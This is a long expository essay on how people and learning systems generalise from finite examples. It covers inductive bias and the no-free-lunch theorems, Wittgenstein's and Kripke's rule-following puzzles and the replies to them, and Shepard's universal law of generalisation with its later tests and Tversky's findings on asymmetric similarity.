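# Whether similarity or simplicity explains how learners generalise from finite examples

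## Why finite examples leave the next case open

Generalising from examples means using a limited number of known cases to respond to new ones. A child who has heard a few hundred plurals can form the plural of a word she has never met, and a neural network trained on labelled photographs will label a new one. Philosophers usually call this induction, and since David Hume in the eighteenth century they have asked what could justify it. Even if induction is justified, there is another puzzle. Any finite set of examples fits many rules that give different answers for the next case, yet people and trained networks usually settle on one way to continue.

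Take the series 1, 2, 4, 8. Most people continue with 16, because each number is double the one before, so that the number at place n is 2ⁿ⁻¹. The economists Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), in *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, set beside this rule the polynomial

g(n) = −(1/3)n⁴ + (7/2)n³ − (73/6)n² + 18n − 8,

which also gives 1, 2, 4 and 8 at the first four places and then gives 7.

A curve can fit the four given numbers and continue with any fifth number, not only 7. One cubic curve fits the four numbers and reaches 15 at the fifth place. Adding a multiple of (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) leaves the first four values unchanged, because the product is zero there. At the fifth place the product is 24, so the choice of multiple determines the fifth number. A multiple of −1/3 subtracts 8 and gives 7. A multiple of 1/24 adds 1 and gives 16, and the resulting curve matches doubling for five numbers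 but gives 31 instead of 32 at the sixth. Seeing 16 would therefore have ruled out g but not this curve. Adding one factor for each further example produces a rival after six examples or six hundred. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of a rule by the data.

A *learner* is anything that forms a general response from finitely many examples, whether a person, an animal, an algorithm or a network. A *hypothesis* is a function or rule that gives an answer for every case. Its *continuation* is the set of answers it gives beyond the examples. Doubling and g are hypotheses that agree on the examples but have different continuations.

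A *representation* is the set of features, or the vocabulary, in which a learner or a theorist describes the cases. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, borrows a textbook example of a conservationist who wants an underwater camera to count passing seabass. Before any learning starts, she picks two features, the size of the main object in the picture and the average brightness, so each picture becomes a point in a square. If two pictures match on both features, every hypothesis available to her gives them the same label, even if one shows a seabass and the other a boot.

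### Biases that exclude and biases that rank

A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever, apart from the examples, makes it adopt one hypothesis over others that fit equally well. This usage, which implies no criticism, goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another besides consistency with the examples. Gordon and Desjardins quote his definition in a survey of the subject and then broaden it.

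A bias can exclude some hypotheses or rank them all. A learner that considers only straight lines will never arrive at a parabola, however many points on one it sees. A learner that ranks hypotheses keeps every one available, but it prefers some to others and turns to a less preferred one only when the examples require it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the first kind a restriction bias and the second a soft bias.

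The difference appears when an example breaks the doubling pattern, such as a fifth number of 7. A learner that allowed only rules of repeated multiplication has no hypothesis left, while one that ranked doubling first and polynomials lower moves on to the next rule that fits. The two learners gave identical answers until that fifth number, so a short record of someone's answers may not reveal which kind of bias produced them.

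Wilson's running example is also a polynomial. He lets the learner use very high powers of x but penalises each coefficient, and the penalty grows with the power, so an x⁷ term is penalised more heavily than an x² term. If the points lie on a line, the learner returns the line, although countless wigglier curves also fit them. He tried this on three curve-fitting problems of differing complexity, with varying amounts of data. Averaged over 100 fits, a penalised polynomial of order 15 did at least as well as both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of order 15 at every sample size. Wilson chose the three problems himself, so they don't prove much about the world, but they do show that a learner can keep a huge stock of hypotheses and still choose well among them. He thinks neural networks generalise in much this way. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution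 to a debate about language models and linguistics, similarly argues that the hard limits on what a large network could represent matter less to its inductive bias than the soft constraints within those limits.

### Eight completions

A case small enough to count in full shows how little examples settle by themselves. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no features: whether it is hot, whether it is brightly coloured, and whether it reeks. These features make 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A hypothesis labels each kind "tasty" or "not", so there are 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses.

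Suppose our taster has tried five of the eight kinds. Her five verdicts eliminate 248 hypotheses and leave 8. Those 8 all match her verdicts, and together they cover every possible combination of verdicts on the three untasted kinds. For any one untasted kind, four of the 8 hypotheses label it "tasty" and four label it "not".

Whatever answers a learner gives for the three rows, one of the eight completions matches all three answers, three match two, three match one, and one matches none. The average number of correct answers is therefore (3 + 6 + 3 + 0)/8 = 1.5 out of 3, or half. If all five bowls so far were horrible, a learner that predicts three more horrible bowls averages one half, and so does a learner that predicts the next three won't be horrible.

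*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general form of this arithmetic. With n possible cases, k possible answers and m examples, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the examples, and they split evenly over the k answers at every unseen case. Reasoning with probabilities does not by itself change this. A *prior* is the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing the examples. A learner who starts with an equal prior for all 256 hypotheses ends up with equal probabilities for the 8 that fit the examples, so her estimate for an untasted row is still fifty-fifty.

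Considering only a small class of hypotheses doesn't settle the next case, because the prediction can depend on which small class one chooses. Ebtekar and colleagues work with whole numbers that wrap round at 19, like the hours on a 19-hour clock, and with three observations, in which 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8, and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is that every number goes to itself, so 0 goes to 0. That guess belongs to the class of straight lines, which has 361 members. The function x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fits the observations just as well but sends 0 to 9. It belongs to the class of cubics that begin x³ − 4x², which also has 361 members. The second class was chosen to suit the data, as most readers will suspect. Still, apart from our prior preference for lines, the two cases are formally symmetric, and counting hypotheses gives no reason to start with one class instead of the other.

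### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

The no-free-lunch theorems extend this counting argument to learning algorithms in general. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, the paper that made them well known, Wolpert (1996) looked at error on cases outside the training examples. He proved that, when error is measured by counting right and wrong answers, for any two algorithms there are "as many" target functions on which the first does better as on which the second does.

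This holds even for procedures that seem like common sense. In cross-validation, a scientist holds back part of the data, trains several algorithms on the rest, and keeps the one that does best on the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation is the same except that she keeps the one that does worst. On Wolpert's average, the two procedures perform equally well.

The average relies on an assumption, because it gives every target function equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, building on earlier critics, object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely whatever the examples were, the examples carry no information about those cases, so all learners perform equally well on average.

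Wolpert denies that he ever recommended the equal weighting. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he describes it as a tool for proving things about unequal weightings, and says the real lesson is that an algorithm performs well to the extent that it is aligned with the distribution of problems it meets. He adds that even if the real world is not uniform, it might be non-uniform in a way that favours anti-cross-validation, and that if one averages over all possible distributions, the algorithms tie again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer, it seems correctly, that this average is the same equal weighting moved up one level and needs a defence just as much.

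A weaker claim, which needs no averaging, is that any algorithm that goes from examples alone to a hypothesis fails in some situation where another algorithm succeeds. In the oatmeal case, however a learner fills in the last three rows, one possible completion makes all three answers wrong, and a learner that gave the opposite answers would be right. So every such learner has a bias that is unsuited to at least one situation.

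Sterkenburg and Grünwald think some learners are still better justified than others, because many standard algorithms take both the examples and a set of hypotheses supplied by the user, and can be justified relative to that set. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the hypothesis in the set with the fewest errors on the examples. If the examples are independent draws from the same source as the future cases, its expected error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the set by at most √(ln N / 2n), where N is the number of hypotheses and n the number of examples. With a million hypotheses and a thousand examples, the excess is at most about 8 percentage points. The reverse procedure, which picks the hypothesis with the most errors, lacks this justification because its expected error approaches that of the worst hypothesis in the set.

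The oatmeal table shows how much a bias can contribute. Suppose the taster considers only rules that depend on a single feature, such as "tasty if and only if hot" or "tasty if and only if it doesn't reek". There are six of these, and any two of them disagree on at least four of the eight rows. Only three rows are untasted, so whichever five bowls she tries, at most one of the six rules fits the results. If the true rule is among the six, she will predict every remaining bowl correctly. If it isn't, she has no such assurance, and the guarantee doesn't establish whether the true rule is among the six. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this. They say the question of why anyone should trust the chosen set of hypotheses is the old problem of induction again.

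A learner also cannot get its first bias from experience. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that learning a bias from past problems is itself a learning problem, with the past problems as its examples, so the same count applies. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature computes one fixed function on the 19-hour clock and survives a day only if it answers that day's input correctly. If the founding population contains all functions in equal numbers, then after three days of selection the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth. Real organisms presumably had a better start, because simple chemical machinery computes some functions far more easily than others.

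### Selection, accuracy and content

So a learner must have some bias, but "why did it generalise like that?" can still mean several things. Straight lines joining every pair of marked points on a circle divide its interior into regions. If no three lines cross at the same spot inside the circle, one, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. A pupil who is given these four counts and asked for the next two writes 16 and 32.

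The question of *selection* is why she chose doubling when the quartic curve fits the four counts equally well. An answer would describe something about her, perhaps her schooling or a general human preference. The question of *accuracy* is whether her continuation is right. Five points make 16 regions, but six make 31, so she is right for five points and wrong for six. If the numbers had come from a bacterium that divides every hour, the same selection would have been right both times.

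Suppose next that she stops there and never thinks about the series again. Her answers all fit doubling, but they also fit the rule "double up to the sixth place, then repeat 32 for ever". The question of *content* is what makes it true that she was following the first rule and not the second. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised it with the example of a pupil who continues a series in an unexpected way, and Saul Kripke with an invented arithmetical function called quus. The correct count of regions doesn't help answer it, and a causal explanation of how she came to write 32 doesn't obviously answer it either.

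These questions are easily confused. The no-free-lunch theorems are about accuracy, so they don't stop us from explaining why a learner selects the generalisation it does. A learner needs a bias to select any generalisation, but that doesn't mean its bias is a good one. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) makes this point by observing that, among the generalisations that fit the examples, at least one is wrong about every new case. A learner biased towards that generalisation would do better by guessing.

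Gilboa and Samuelson have a more encouraging result about the long run. They consider a learner who ranks all theories before seeing any data and always predicts with the highest-ranked theory not yet refuted. If the process is deterministic, the theories can form a single list, and the true one is on it, then each mistake eliminates the theory in use. A learner whose list has the truth in place k therefore makes at most k − 1 mistakes. A learner who looks only at fit, and treats all unrefuted theories alike, may never do better than chance. Gilboa and Samuelson conclude that in the long run the content of the ranking matters much less than having a sufficiently fine one. But k may be enormous, and after any finite set of examples most of the mistakes may still lie ahead. To do well on few examples, a learner must have the truth, or something close to it, near the top of the list.

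Similarity and simplicity are the two leading candidates for what shapes the bias of people and networks. On the similarity account, a learner responds to a new case as it responded to the examples most like it, with closer examples counting for more. On the simplicity account, a learner adopts the simplest hypothesis that fits the examples. Neither account yields a prediction until someone has chosen a representation in which to compare the cases or state the hypotheses. Nelson Goodman raised a problem about this choice with his invented colour word "grue".

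## Wittgenstein's rule-following problem and Kripke's version of it

In remark 185 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a teacher who trains a pupil to write out number series on command. At the order "+2", the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and he does every exercise up to 1000 correctly. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, but the pupil doesn't see what is wrong. He points at the series and says that he went on in the same way.

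Repeating the old examples won't help the pupil, because he agrees with all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Wittgenstein compares him to someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back to the wrist.

The teacher will want to say that he meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, Ginsborg (2020) traces Wittgenstein's treatment of this reply. In §186, Wittgenstein asks whether the teacher also meant, when he gave the order, that the pupil should write 1868 after 1866 and 100036 after 100034. There are infinitely many such steps, so the teacher can't have thought of each one. In §187, Wittgenstein allows him to say that he already knew what should follow 1000, but this amounts to saying that he would have answered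 1002 if asked.

### Interpretation and sameness

If the teacher rephrases the rule as "write the next number but one after every number you write", the pupil may take "every number" to mean every number up to 1000, and he can also take the words of any further explanation in his own way. In §201 Wittgenstein turns this difficulty into the paradox that a rule could not determine any course of action, because any course of action accords with the rule on some interpretation. The same action conflicts with the rule on some other interpretation, so there would be neither accord nor conflict.

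In the same remark, Wittgenstein traces the paradox to a misunderstanding. He says there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. People show this grasp from case to case in what they call following the rule and going against it. Philosophers still disagree about whether this removes the problem.

Wittgenstein remarks in §225 that the uses of "rule" and "same" are interwoven. Someone following "add 2" does the same as before when he writes 1002 after 1000, but someone following the pupil's rule does the same as before when he writes 1004, because he is still applying the one rule he was following all along. What counts as the same step depends on the rule. "Go on in the same way" therefore means "write 1002" only to someone who already has the rule "add 2", so it can't be what picks out that rule for him.

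Ginsborg collects similar cases. In §226 someone writes 1, 3, 5, 7 by the formula 2x − 1 and wonders whether he is always doing the same thing or something different each time. Both descriptions are fair, because he keeps using the same formula but writes a new number at each step. In his 1939 lectures Wittgenstein imagines a person who squares the numbers up to 99, writes 20,000 for 100, and claims to have done the same as before. Since 100 already differs from 99, we can't judge his claim without specifying which differences matter.

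Similarity could still explain what the pupil does. His nervous system may treat certain steps as alike before anyone has stated a rule, and other people's may treat different steps as alike. But the explanation has to specify this measure of similarity independently of the rule. If 1002 counts as the most similar next step only because it comes from adding 2, the appeal to similarity adds nothing to the explanation.

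### Plus and quus

The American philosopher and logician Saul Kripke drew a far more drastic argument from these remarks in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Green (2021) points out in *Explaining away Kripke's Wittgenstein* that Kripke presented it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, not as his own view.

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "+" she had always meant *quaddition*, or quus:

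x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, she should have answered 5 to be consistent with what she meant before. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but if it is false, something must make it false. The steps below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), with an example from Green.

1. If she meant addition and not quaddition, some fact made this so.
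2. Her past answers do not supply the fact. She had added only numbers below 57, where the two functions agree.
3. Instructions that she gave herself do not supply it either. Suppose she had learned to count out x marbles, count out y marbles, push the heaps together and count the result. The sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant *quount*, which is like counting except that it gives 5 for any heap made from two heaps of which one had 57 marbles or more. If she explains what she meant by "count", he can do the same with the words of her explanation.
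4. Nothing else about her supplies it. Kripke considers her dispositions to answer, a machine that embodies addition, a mental image, a special feeling of meaning plus, her grasp of an abstract meaning, and a basic state of meaning addition, and he rejects each of them. He also rejects the reply that addition is the simpler hypothesis, because simplicity can help choose between hypotheses but can't tell us what either one states.
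5. So there was no fact about which function she meant.
6. The argument works as well for the present as for the past, so she doesn't mean addition now either.

The argument also applies outside arithmetic. Reiland's *Rule-Following II* uses Kripke's example of a "tabair", which is either a table anywhere except the base of the Eiffel Tower or a chair at its base. If someone has never visited the tower, their past use of the word "table" fits tabairs as well as it fits tables. If the argument succeeds, no word means anything, and it seems that no thought has any content. Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable", so the argument is interesting because we want to find out where it goes wrong.

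### What an answer has to do

Kripke sets two conditions on the missing fact. Under the extension condition, it must single out addition, so that 110 is the correct answer to 55 + 55, 125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57, and so on for every pair of numbers. Under the guidance condition, it must also show why the woman is justified in answering 125, so that her answer is more than "an unjustified leap in the dark". Some philosophers read the guidance condition as the claim that meaning creates obligations, so that she *ought* to answer 125. Others read it as the claim that her grasp of the meaning must guide her and give her something to cite in her defence.

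Reiland argues that the guidance condition applies to the use of words but not to all thought. People speak intentionally, and an intention already has content, so having content can't always be something people do under guidance. If he is right, an account of what a pigeon represents only has to get the extension right, without explaining how the pigeon could justify itself.

Kripke thought the trouble came from asking a finite mind to hold a rule with infinitely many applications. Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, replies that a mind needs only a process it can carry on indefinitely, not an infinite list of answers. That seems correct, but the sceptic can still ask what makes the process one of adding rather than quadding. Kripke noted that even an infinite addition table in the mind would not help, since it too could be interpreted in a non-standard way. Lawson concludes that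 the real tension is between guidance, which people find compelling when they consider their own case from the inside, and the possibility of error, which they find compelling when they watch others from the outside. A single fact has trouble satisfying both points of view.

Kripke's sceptic raises a doubt about content, whereas Hume's doubt about induction concerns accuracy. Hume's problem arises because people know only some of the facts, and someone who could see the whole future wouldn't have it. Kripke's sceptic grants the woman a perfect memory and complete knowledge of her own mind and behaviour. Green stresses that she may cite any fact in the universe, including facts she doesn't know. No one doubts that 68 plus 57 is 125. The sceptic asks whether all these facts together make it true that she meant plus.

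### Dispositions to answer

The most widely discussed reply is that to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to answer with the sum. The woman was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked her, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

One objection is that some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. A version of quaddition that differs from addition only for such numbers therefore fits her dispositions perfectly. Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary dispositions also extend to situations that could never happen. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay on the way there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing its nature, whereas the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to do these sums. With a brain like that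 she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't infer from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

Mistakes cause a second difficulty. Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong, but if his dispositions fix his meaning, he means a different function and 28 is the right answer. Kripke's main, more general objection is that a disposition determines what people will say, while meaning is supposed to determine what they should say.

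Jared Warren offered a more careful version in 2020. He counts only the answers a person gives in normal situations, when she is clear-headed and nothing interferes with her thinking. Her disposition must also be stable, meaning that the share of wrong sums approaches zero as she answers more questions. For very large numbers, he appeals to complex dispositions built from simple ones. For instance, adding two long numbers is a chain of single-digit additions and carries, each of which she can do.

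Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, object that the woman could have this disposition and still mean some quus-like function and regularly make mistakes about it. They argue that Warren could exclude every such function only by including in his definition of a normal situation the condition that she means addition, which is what he set out to explain. Warren could answer that the case they describe is impossible on his theory, which defines meaning addition as having the disposition.

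Andrea Guardo's objection, which Reiland reports, is harder to answer. The woman's actual dispositions include the disposition to slip when she is tired. Guardo asks why only the dispositions she has when clear-headed should fix what she means. Excluding the others because they lead to mistakes would assume that she means addition, since her answers count as mistakes only if she does.

Reiland also describes a problem, due to Lane, that brings back the difficulty about sameness. A disposition to say "table" near tables is a disposition to repeat one word, but the sounds a person makes vary between occasions. If grouping these sounds as the same word requires a rule, the theory already assumes some rule-following. Reiland thinks these problems are much worse for word meaning than for mental content, since the mind presumably doesn't follow a rule in using its own symbols.

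### Correction and shared practice

Kripke, answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, concedes to the sceptic that no fact about a person makes it true that they mean addition. He asks instead when people are prepared to say that someone means addition. They say it of Jones if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for easy sums, and if his errors look like ordinary slips rather than like answering 5 to 68 + 57. This practice is useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs to know whether the grocer will go on counting as she does. Kripke compares his answer to Hume's treatment of causation.

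But the practice itself follows a rule, roughly "say that Jones means addition only if his answers agree with ours". The sceptic can ask what makes it true that the community follows this rule and not one that changes next year. If no facts settle which rule anyone follows, no facts settle which rule the community follows. Someone might go further than Kripke and claim that the community's agreed answers settle which rule each member follows. That would explain how Smith can be wrong when everyone else answers 38, but not how everyone could be wrong together. The whole community has also added only finitely many numbers.

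Pettit's *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* gives shared practice a larger role. He imagines creatures much like us who don't yet follow rules, and asks what would lead them to start. For him, following a rule means consciously trying to get something right while knowing one may fail.

These creatures begin with an ability that many animals have. A pigeon that gets food for pecking at triangular doors will peck at new triangular doors that differ in other ways, because they all strike it as alike. But the pigeon attends only to the doors, and it doesn't think about triangularity or try to apply the concept correctly.

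Acting together demands more of the creatures. To hunt one kind of animal as a group, they must think about the kind itself and expect their partners to have it in mind, and they would probably invent a sign for it, such as "tigroo". If two of them then disagree about whether some animal is a tigroo, nothing so far stops them from leaving the disagreement unresolved, each with a private use of the sign.

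In Pettit's account, teaching changes this. A teacher and a learner assume they are talking about one common kind, so if they disagree, one of them must be wrong. They look for something that could have misled one of them, such as distance or poor eyesight, and they often check what most others would say. They defer to the majority because a lone dissenter is more likely to have been misled. Each thus comes to treat their own reaction as evidence, which others can correct.

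Pettit wrote this version of the story partly in reply to Miller, who had suggested that an earlier one presupposed the rule-following it claimed to explain. The new version plausibly explains how creatures could come to see themselves as fallible, which the simple appeal to dispositions could not do. It is less clear that it determines what they are talking about. If they all react alike, they will agree about every animal they meet. But they would agree in the same way if they were talking about a different kind, one that differs from tigroos only in cases none of them will meet, so no correction will reveal the difference.

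### Appropriateness and meaning as basic facts

Ginsborg thinks most readers of §185 start too late, because the pupil's lessons begin in §143, where he copies the numerals from 0 to 9, long before he meets the sign "+2". A one-year-old can learn to clap whenever an adult claps, well before anyone would credit her with a rule about clapping. Ginsborg holds that such a child can recognise her next step as appropriate to what came before without having a rule in mind. In this primitive sense of "appropriate", 1002 is appropriate after 0, 2, 4, …, 1000 and 1004 is not.

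She also applies the point to the word "same". In §208 Wittgenstein describes how to teach the word with samples of colours, lengths and shapes. A child who learns it this way has to recognise which further uses are appropriate before being able to follow an instruction to do the same. So the child's sense of what is appropriate can't rest on a rule to do the same.

On this view, a person means something by a word if she is disposed to use it in certain ways and takes those uses to be appropriate. This partly meets the guidance condition. The woman who answers 125 regards that answer as appropriate given her earlier use of "+", and she doesn't have to defend a theory about what she meant.

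The extension condition is harder for Ginsborg to meet. The learner's disposition still has to determine which function she means, so the objection about large numbers applies again. Adrian Haddock adds that the sceptic can ask whether the learner takes her answer to be correct or merely *quorrect*, meaning correct until a certain time and not correct afterwards. Ginsborg replies that correctness is a special case that permits no such variant, but Reiland thinks she needs to say more. The pupil in §185 is also a problem for Ginsborg, because he too finds his next step appropriate. She can insist that 1002 fits and that he is wrong. But then the fit is something more than anyone's feeling of fit, and she treats it as a basic fact.

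Other philosophers treat meaning as basic. On their view, the woman meant addition, and what this consists in can't be described in other terms. Kripke found the idea desperate because it leaves the basic state completely mysterious, and he could not see how any finite state could resist a quus-like interpretation. John McDowell replies that this worry assumes that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting, which Wittgenstein warns against in §201. Boghossian argues that Kripke would have to show that something is wrong with irreducible facts about content, and that he never does. Tyler Burge holds that representation is a basic notion in psychology and that some of our capacities for it are innate. He thinks evolution selected minds that represent bodies rather than some bent variant, although our ancestors' encounters with bodies were finite too.

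Green argues that Kripke's sceptic fails on either of two views about explaining people by their reasons. On the first, this is ordinary empirical explanation, so we can believe in meanings for the same reason we believe in mitochondria, which is that they are part of a well-confirmed theory. On the second, it involves holding people to standards of correct thought, so whoever gives the explanation has to assume that the person already has some meaningful thoughts, and Kripke gives no good reason to forbid this assumption.

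These replies make it reasonable to go on believing in meaning without an account of it. They do not explain how a child who has seen a few hundred sums gets into the basic state of meaning addition. Boghossian raises another puzzle about what happens once she is in that state. Suppose I accept the rule of answering every email as soon as it arrives. To apply the rule, I have to reason from the rule and the fact that an email has arrived to the conclusion that I should answer it. If reasoning is itself a matter of following rules, I need another rule to apply the first, and so on without end. Reiland prefers to avoid this regress by denying that every inference involves following a rule.

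### What a theory of learning could answer

A theory of learning could explain why nearly all children who have had the usual lessons write 1002 after 1000. It might also predict which lessons, or which kind of brain, would lead a pupil to write 1004. These are questions of selection, and Kripke's argument gives no reason to think they lack answers, because his sceptic grants every fact about what people do and what causes them to do it.

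A theory that predicts a learner's answers can't by itself settle which function he has learned. Suppose a complete theory of Smith's learning predicts every answer he will give, including 28 for 19 + 19, and predicts that he will change it to 38 once a teacher shows him how to carry. He may have learned addition and keep making a slip, or he may have learned a function without carrying, which he computes perfectly until the teacher objects and he switches to another function. Both descriptions fit the theory's predictions.

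To choose between them, we need a further principle about which facts fix what Smith means. Warren would look at the answers Smith gives when clear-headed, and Pettit at the corrections he accepts from others. David Lewis proposed that addition is a more natural thing to mean than its quus-like rivals. Given any of these principles, a theory of learning would supply much of the evidence about Smith, but we can't use it to decide which principle to adopt.

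## Graded similarity as an account of generalisation

When the answers are numbers, the similarity account becomes a formula for a weighted average, in which examples more like the new case have more weight. If the examples x₁, …, xₙ have answers y₁, …, yₙ, and s(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between the new case x and example xᵢ, then

answer(x) = [s(x, x₁)y₁ + … + s(x, xₙ)yₙ] / [s(x, x₁) + … + s(x, xₙ)].

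The formula also covers yes-or-no answers. Suppose a child knows one dog and one cat, and a new animal has a similarity of 0.6 to the dog and 0.2 to the cat. With 1 for "dog" and 0 for "not a dog", the formula gives 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, so she calls the animal a dog with 75% probability.

Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, ask how generalising by similarity differs from following a rule. The rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" either applies to an animal or doesn't, and it ignores the animal's size and colour. A learner who relies on similarity compares a full description of the new animal with equally full descriptions of remembered ones, and the match can be better or worse.

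Any rule can be restated as a similarity measure that counts two cases as perfectly similar if the rule gives the same answer for both and as completely dissimilar if it doesn't. A learner guided by this measure will behave exactly as the rule requires. But, as with Wittgenstein's pupil, a measure that comes from the rule itself explains nothing. Hahn and Chater remark that, on such a loose definition, water would process rocks by similarity, since similar rocks make similar splashes. So the account also needs a learner that actually compares representations.

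### Quine's innate standards and Shepard's law

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought learning could not start without some standard of similarity. In *Natural Kinds* (1969), he traces our success at induction to an innate flair for natural kinds, which are groupings such as species or chemical elements. In a passage quoted in Wikipedia's article *Natural kind*, he imagines rewarding a learner for responding to a red circle. The learner will then respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If all stimuli were equally similar, nobody could form a habit. Quine's argument shows that a learner must start with some standard of similarity, but not which one.

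The psychologist Roger Shepard set out to measure similarity. Pigeons that get food for pecking at a key lit with one wavelength of light will also peck, though less often, when the key shows other wavelengths. If we plot their pecking against wavelength, the curve falls more steeply for some training colours than for others. Shepard stretched some parts of the wavelength scale and squeezed others until the curves were as similar in shape as possible. He called distance on the adjusted scale psychological distance.

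For stimuli that vary in several ways, he used a procedure called multidimensional scaling. An experimenter records pᵢⱼ, the probability that a response learned to stimulus i is given to stimulus j, and combines these probabilities into a similarity score:

sᵢⱼ = √(pᵢⱼpⱼᵢ / pᵢᵢpⱼⱼ).

A computer program then places the stimuli as points in a space, usually one with few dimensions, so that pairs with higher scores lie closer together. The program uses only the order of the scores, so it assumes that generalisation falls with distance but makes no assumption about how steeply.

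Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, reported that the probability of generalising from one stimulus to another falls approximately exponentially with the distance between them. In suitable units, the probability at distance d is e⁻ᵈ, which is 37% at a distance of 1, 14% at 2 and 5% at 3. He showed this pattern in twelve data sets, which covered stimuli including geometric shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals, and colours seen by people and by pigeons. He also derived the curve by assuming a learner who doesn't know how far the class of relevant stimuli extends.

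The law allows two ways of measuring distance. If people can easily attend to one dimension without the other, as with a shape's size and tilt, the distance is the sum of the differences. If the dimensions blend together, as a colour's brightness and saturation do, it is the straight-line distance. Two stimuli that differ by 0.3 on one dimension and 0.4 on the other are therefore 0.7 apart in the first case and 0.5 apart in the second, and the law predicts generalisation of 50% and 61% respectively.

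### Later tests of the law

A weakness in much of this evidence is that the distances come from the same responses they are used to explain. Cheng (2000), in *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, avoided this problem by deriving the scales from theory. Honeybees that had found food at one spot near a landmark also searched at other spots, and their generalisation followed Shepard's curve for both distance and direction from the landmark. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, people made up names for unfamiliar objects, and the chance that two objects received the same name fell exponentially as their dissimilarity increased.

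Speech provides an apparent counterexample. Aldridge (1995), in *Generalization in the vowel space*, objects that Shepard's curve for vowels, which uses physical measures of sound, conflicts with Patricia Kuhl's "magnet effect". Listeners find it hard to tell a very typical vowel from its neighbours, although they can hear a physical difference of the same size between less typical vowels. Shepard's defenders can answer that psychological distances are shorter around a typical vowel. This may well be true, but then we have to learn the distances from listeners rather than from the sound waves.

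Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test, reported in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, using 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They already had 214,200 ratings of how similar the pictures in a pair were. They then collected 390,819 judgments from 2,406 Americans on a different question about the same pairs: if the animal on the left has a certain (fictitious) enzyme, how likely is it that the animal on the right has it too?

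For both questions, the answers fell steeply with distance at first and then levelled off, as Shepard's law predicts. An exponential curve always fitted better than a straight line, but only slightly better for the enzyme question. With animals, the exponential accounted for 52% of the variation and the line for 50%. A quadratic curve did almost as well as the exponential throughout. The results therefore support the law's general shape more strongly than its exact formula.

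Marjieh and colleagues computed the distances for the enzyme question from the enzyme answers, so these curves can't show whether similarity, measured separately, predicts generalisation. The correlations between the enzyme judgments and the similarity judgments come closer to showing this. They were 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Noise explains part of the weak correlation for vegetables. When the researchers randomly split the enzyme ratings for each pair of vegetables into two halves, the halves correlated at only 0.19, so no measure could have predicted the ratings well. People may also attend to different features when they think about enzymes than when they judge overall similarity.

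### Asymmetry and context

The distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A. In the 1970s the psychologist Amos Tversky found that people's judgments of similarity often lack this symmetry. People say that an ellipse is like a circle, or that a portrait resembles its subject, and rarely the reverse. They also judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Shepard's formula can't represent this asymmetry, because it multiplies pᵢⱼ by pⱼᵢ and so gives the same score in both directions.

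Tversky proposed that people judge similarity by comparing lists of features. Shared features increase the similarity, and features that only one of the things has reduce it. If we ask how similar A is to B, the features that only A has count more heavily than those that only B has, because A is the subject of the comparison. Suppose that someone comparing North Korea and China knows three features that they share, one that only North Korea has, and seven that only China has. Let each shared feature add 1, and let each unshared feature subtract 0.8 if it belongs to the subject and 0.2 if it belongs to the other country. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 3 − 0.8 − 1.4 = 0.8, but that of China to North Korea is 3 − 5.6 − 0.2 = −2.8. The second is lower because the person knows more features that only China has, and these count more heavily when China is the subject.

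Similarity judgments also depend on the alternatives people are given. When Tversky asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, people chose Sweden most often. When he replaced Poland with Norway, most people chose Hungary. Seeing Poland and Hungary together had drawn attention to the division between communist and non-communist countries, while seeing Sweden and Norway together drew attention to geography.

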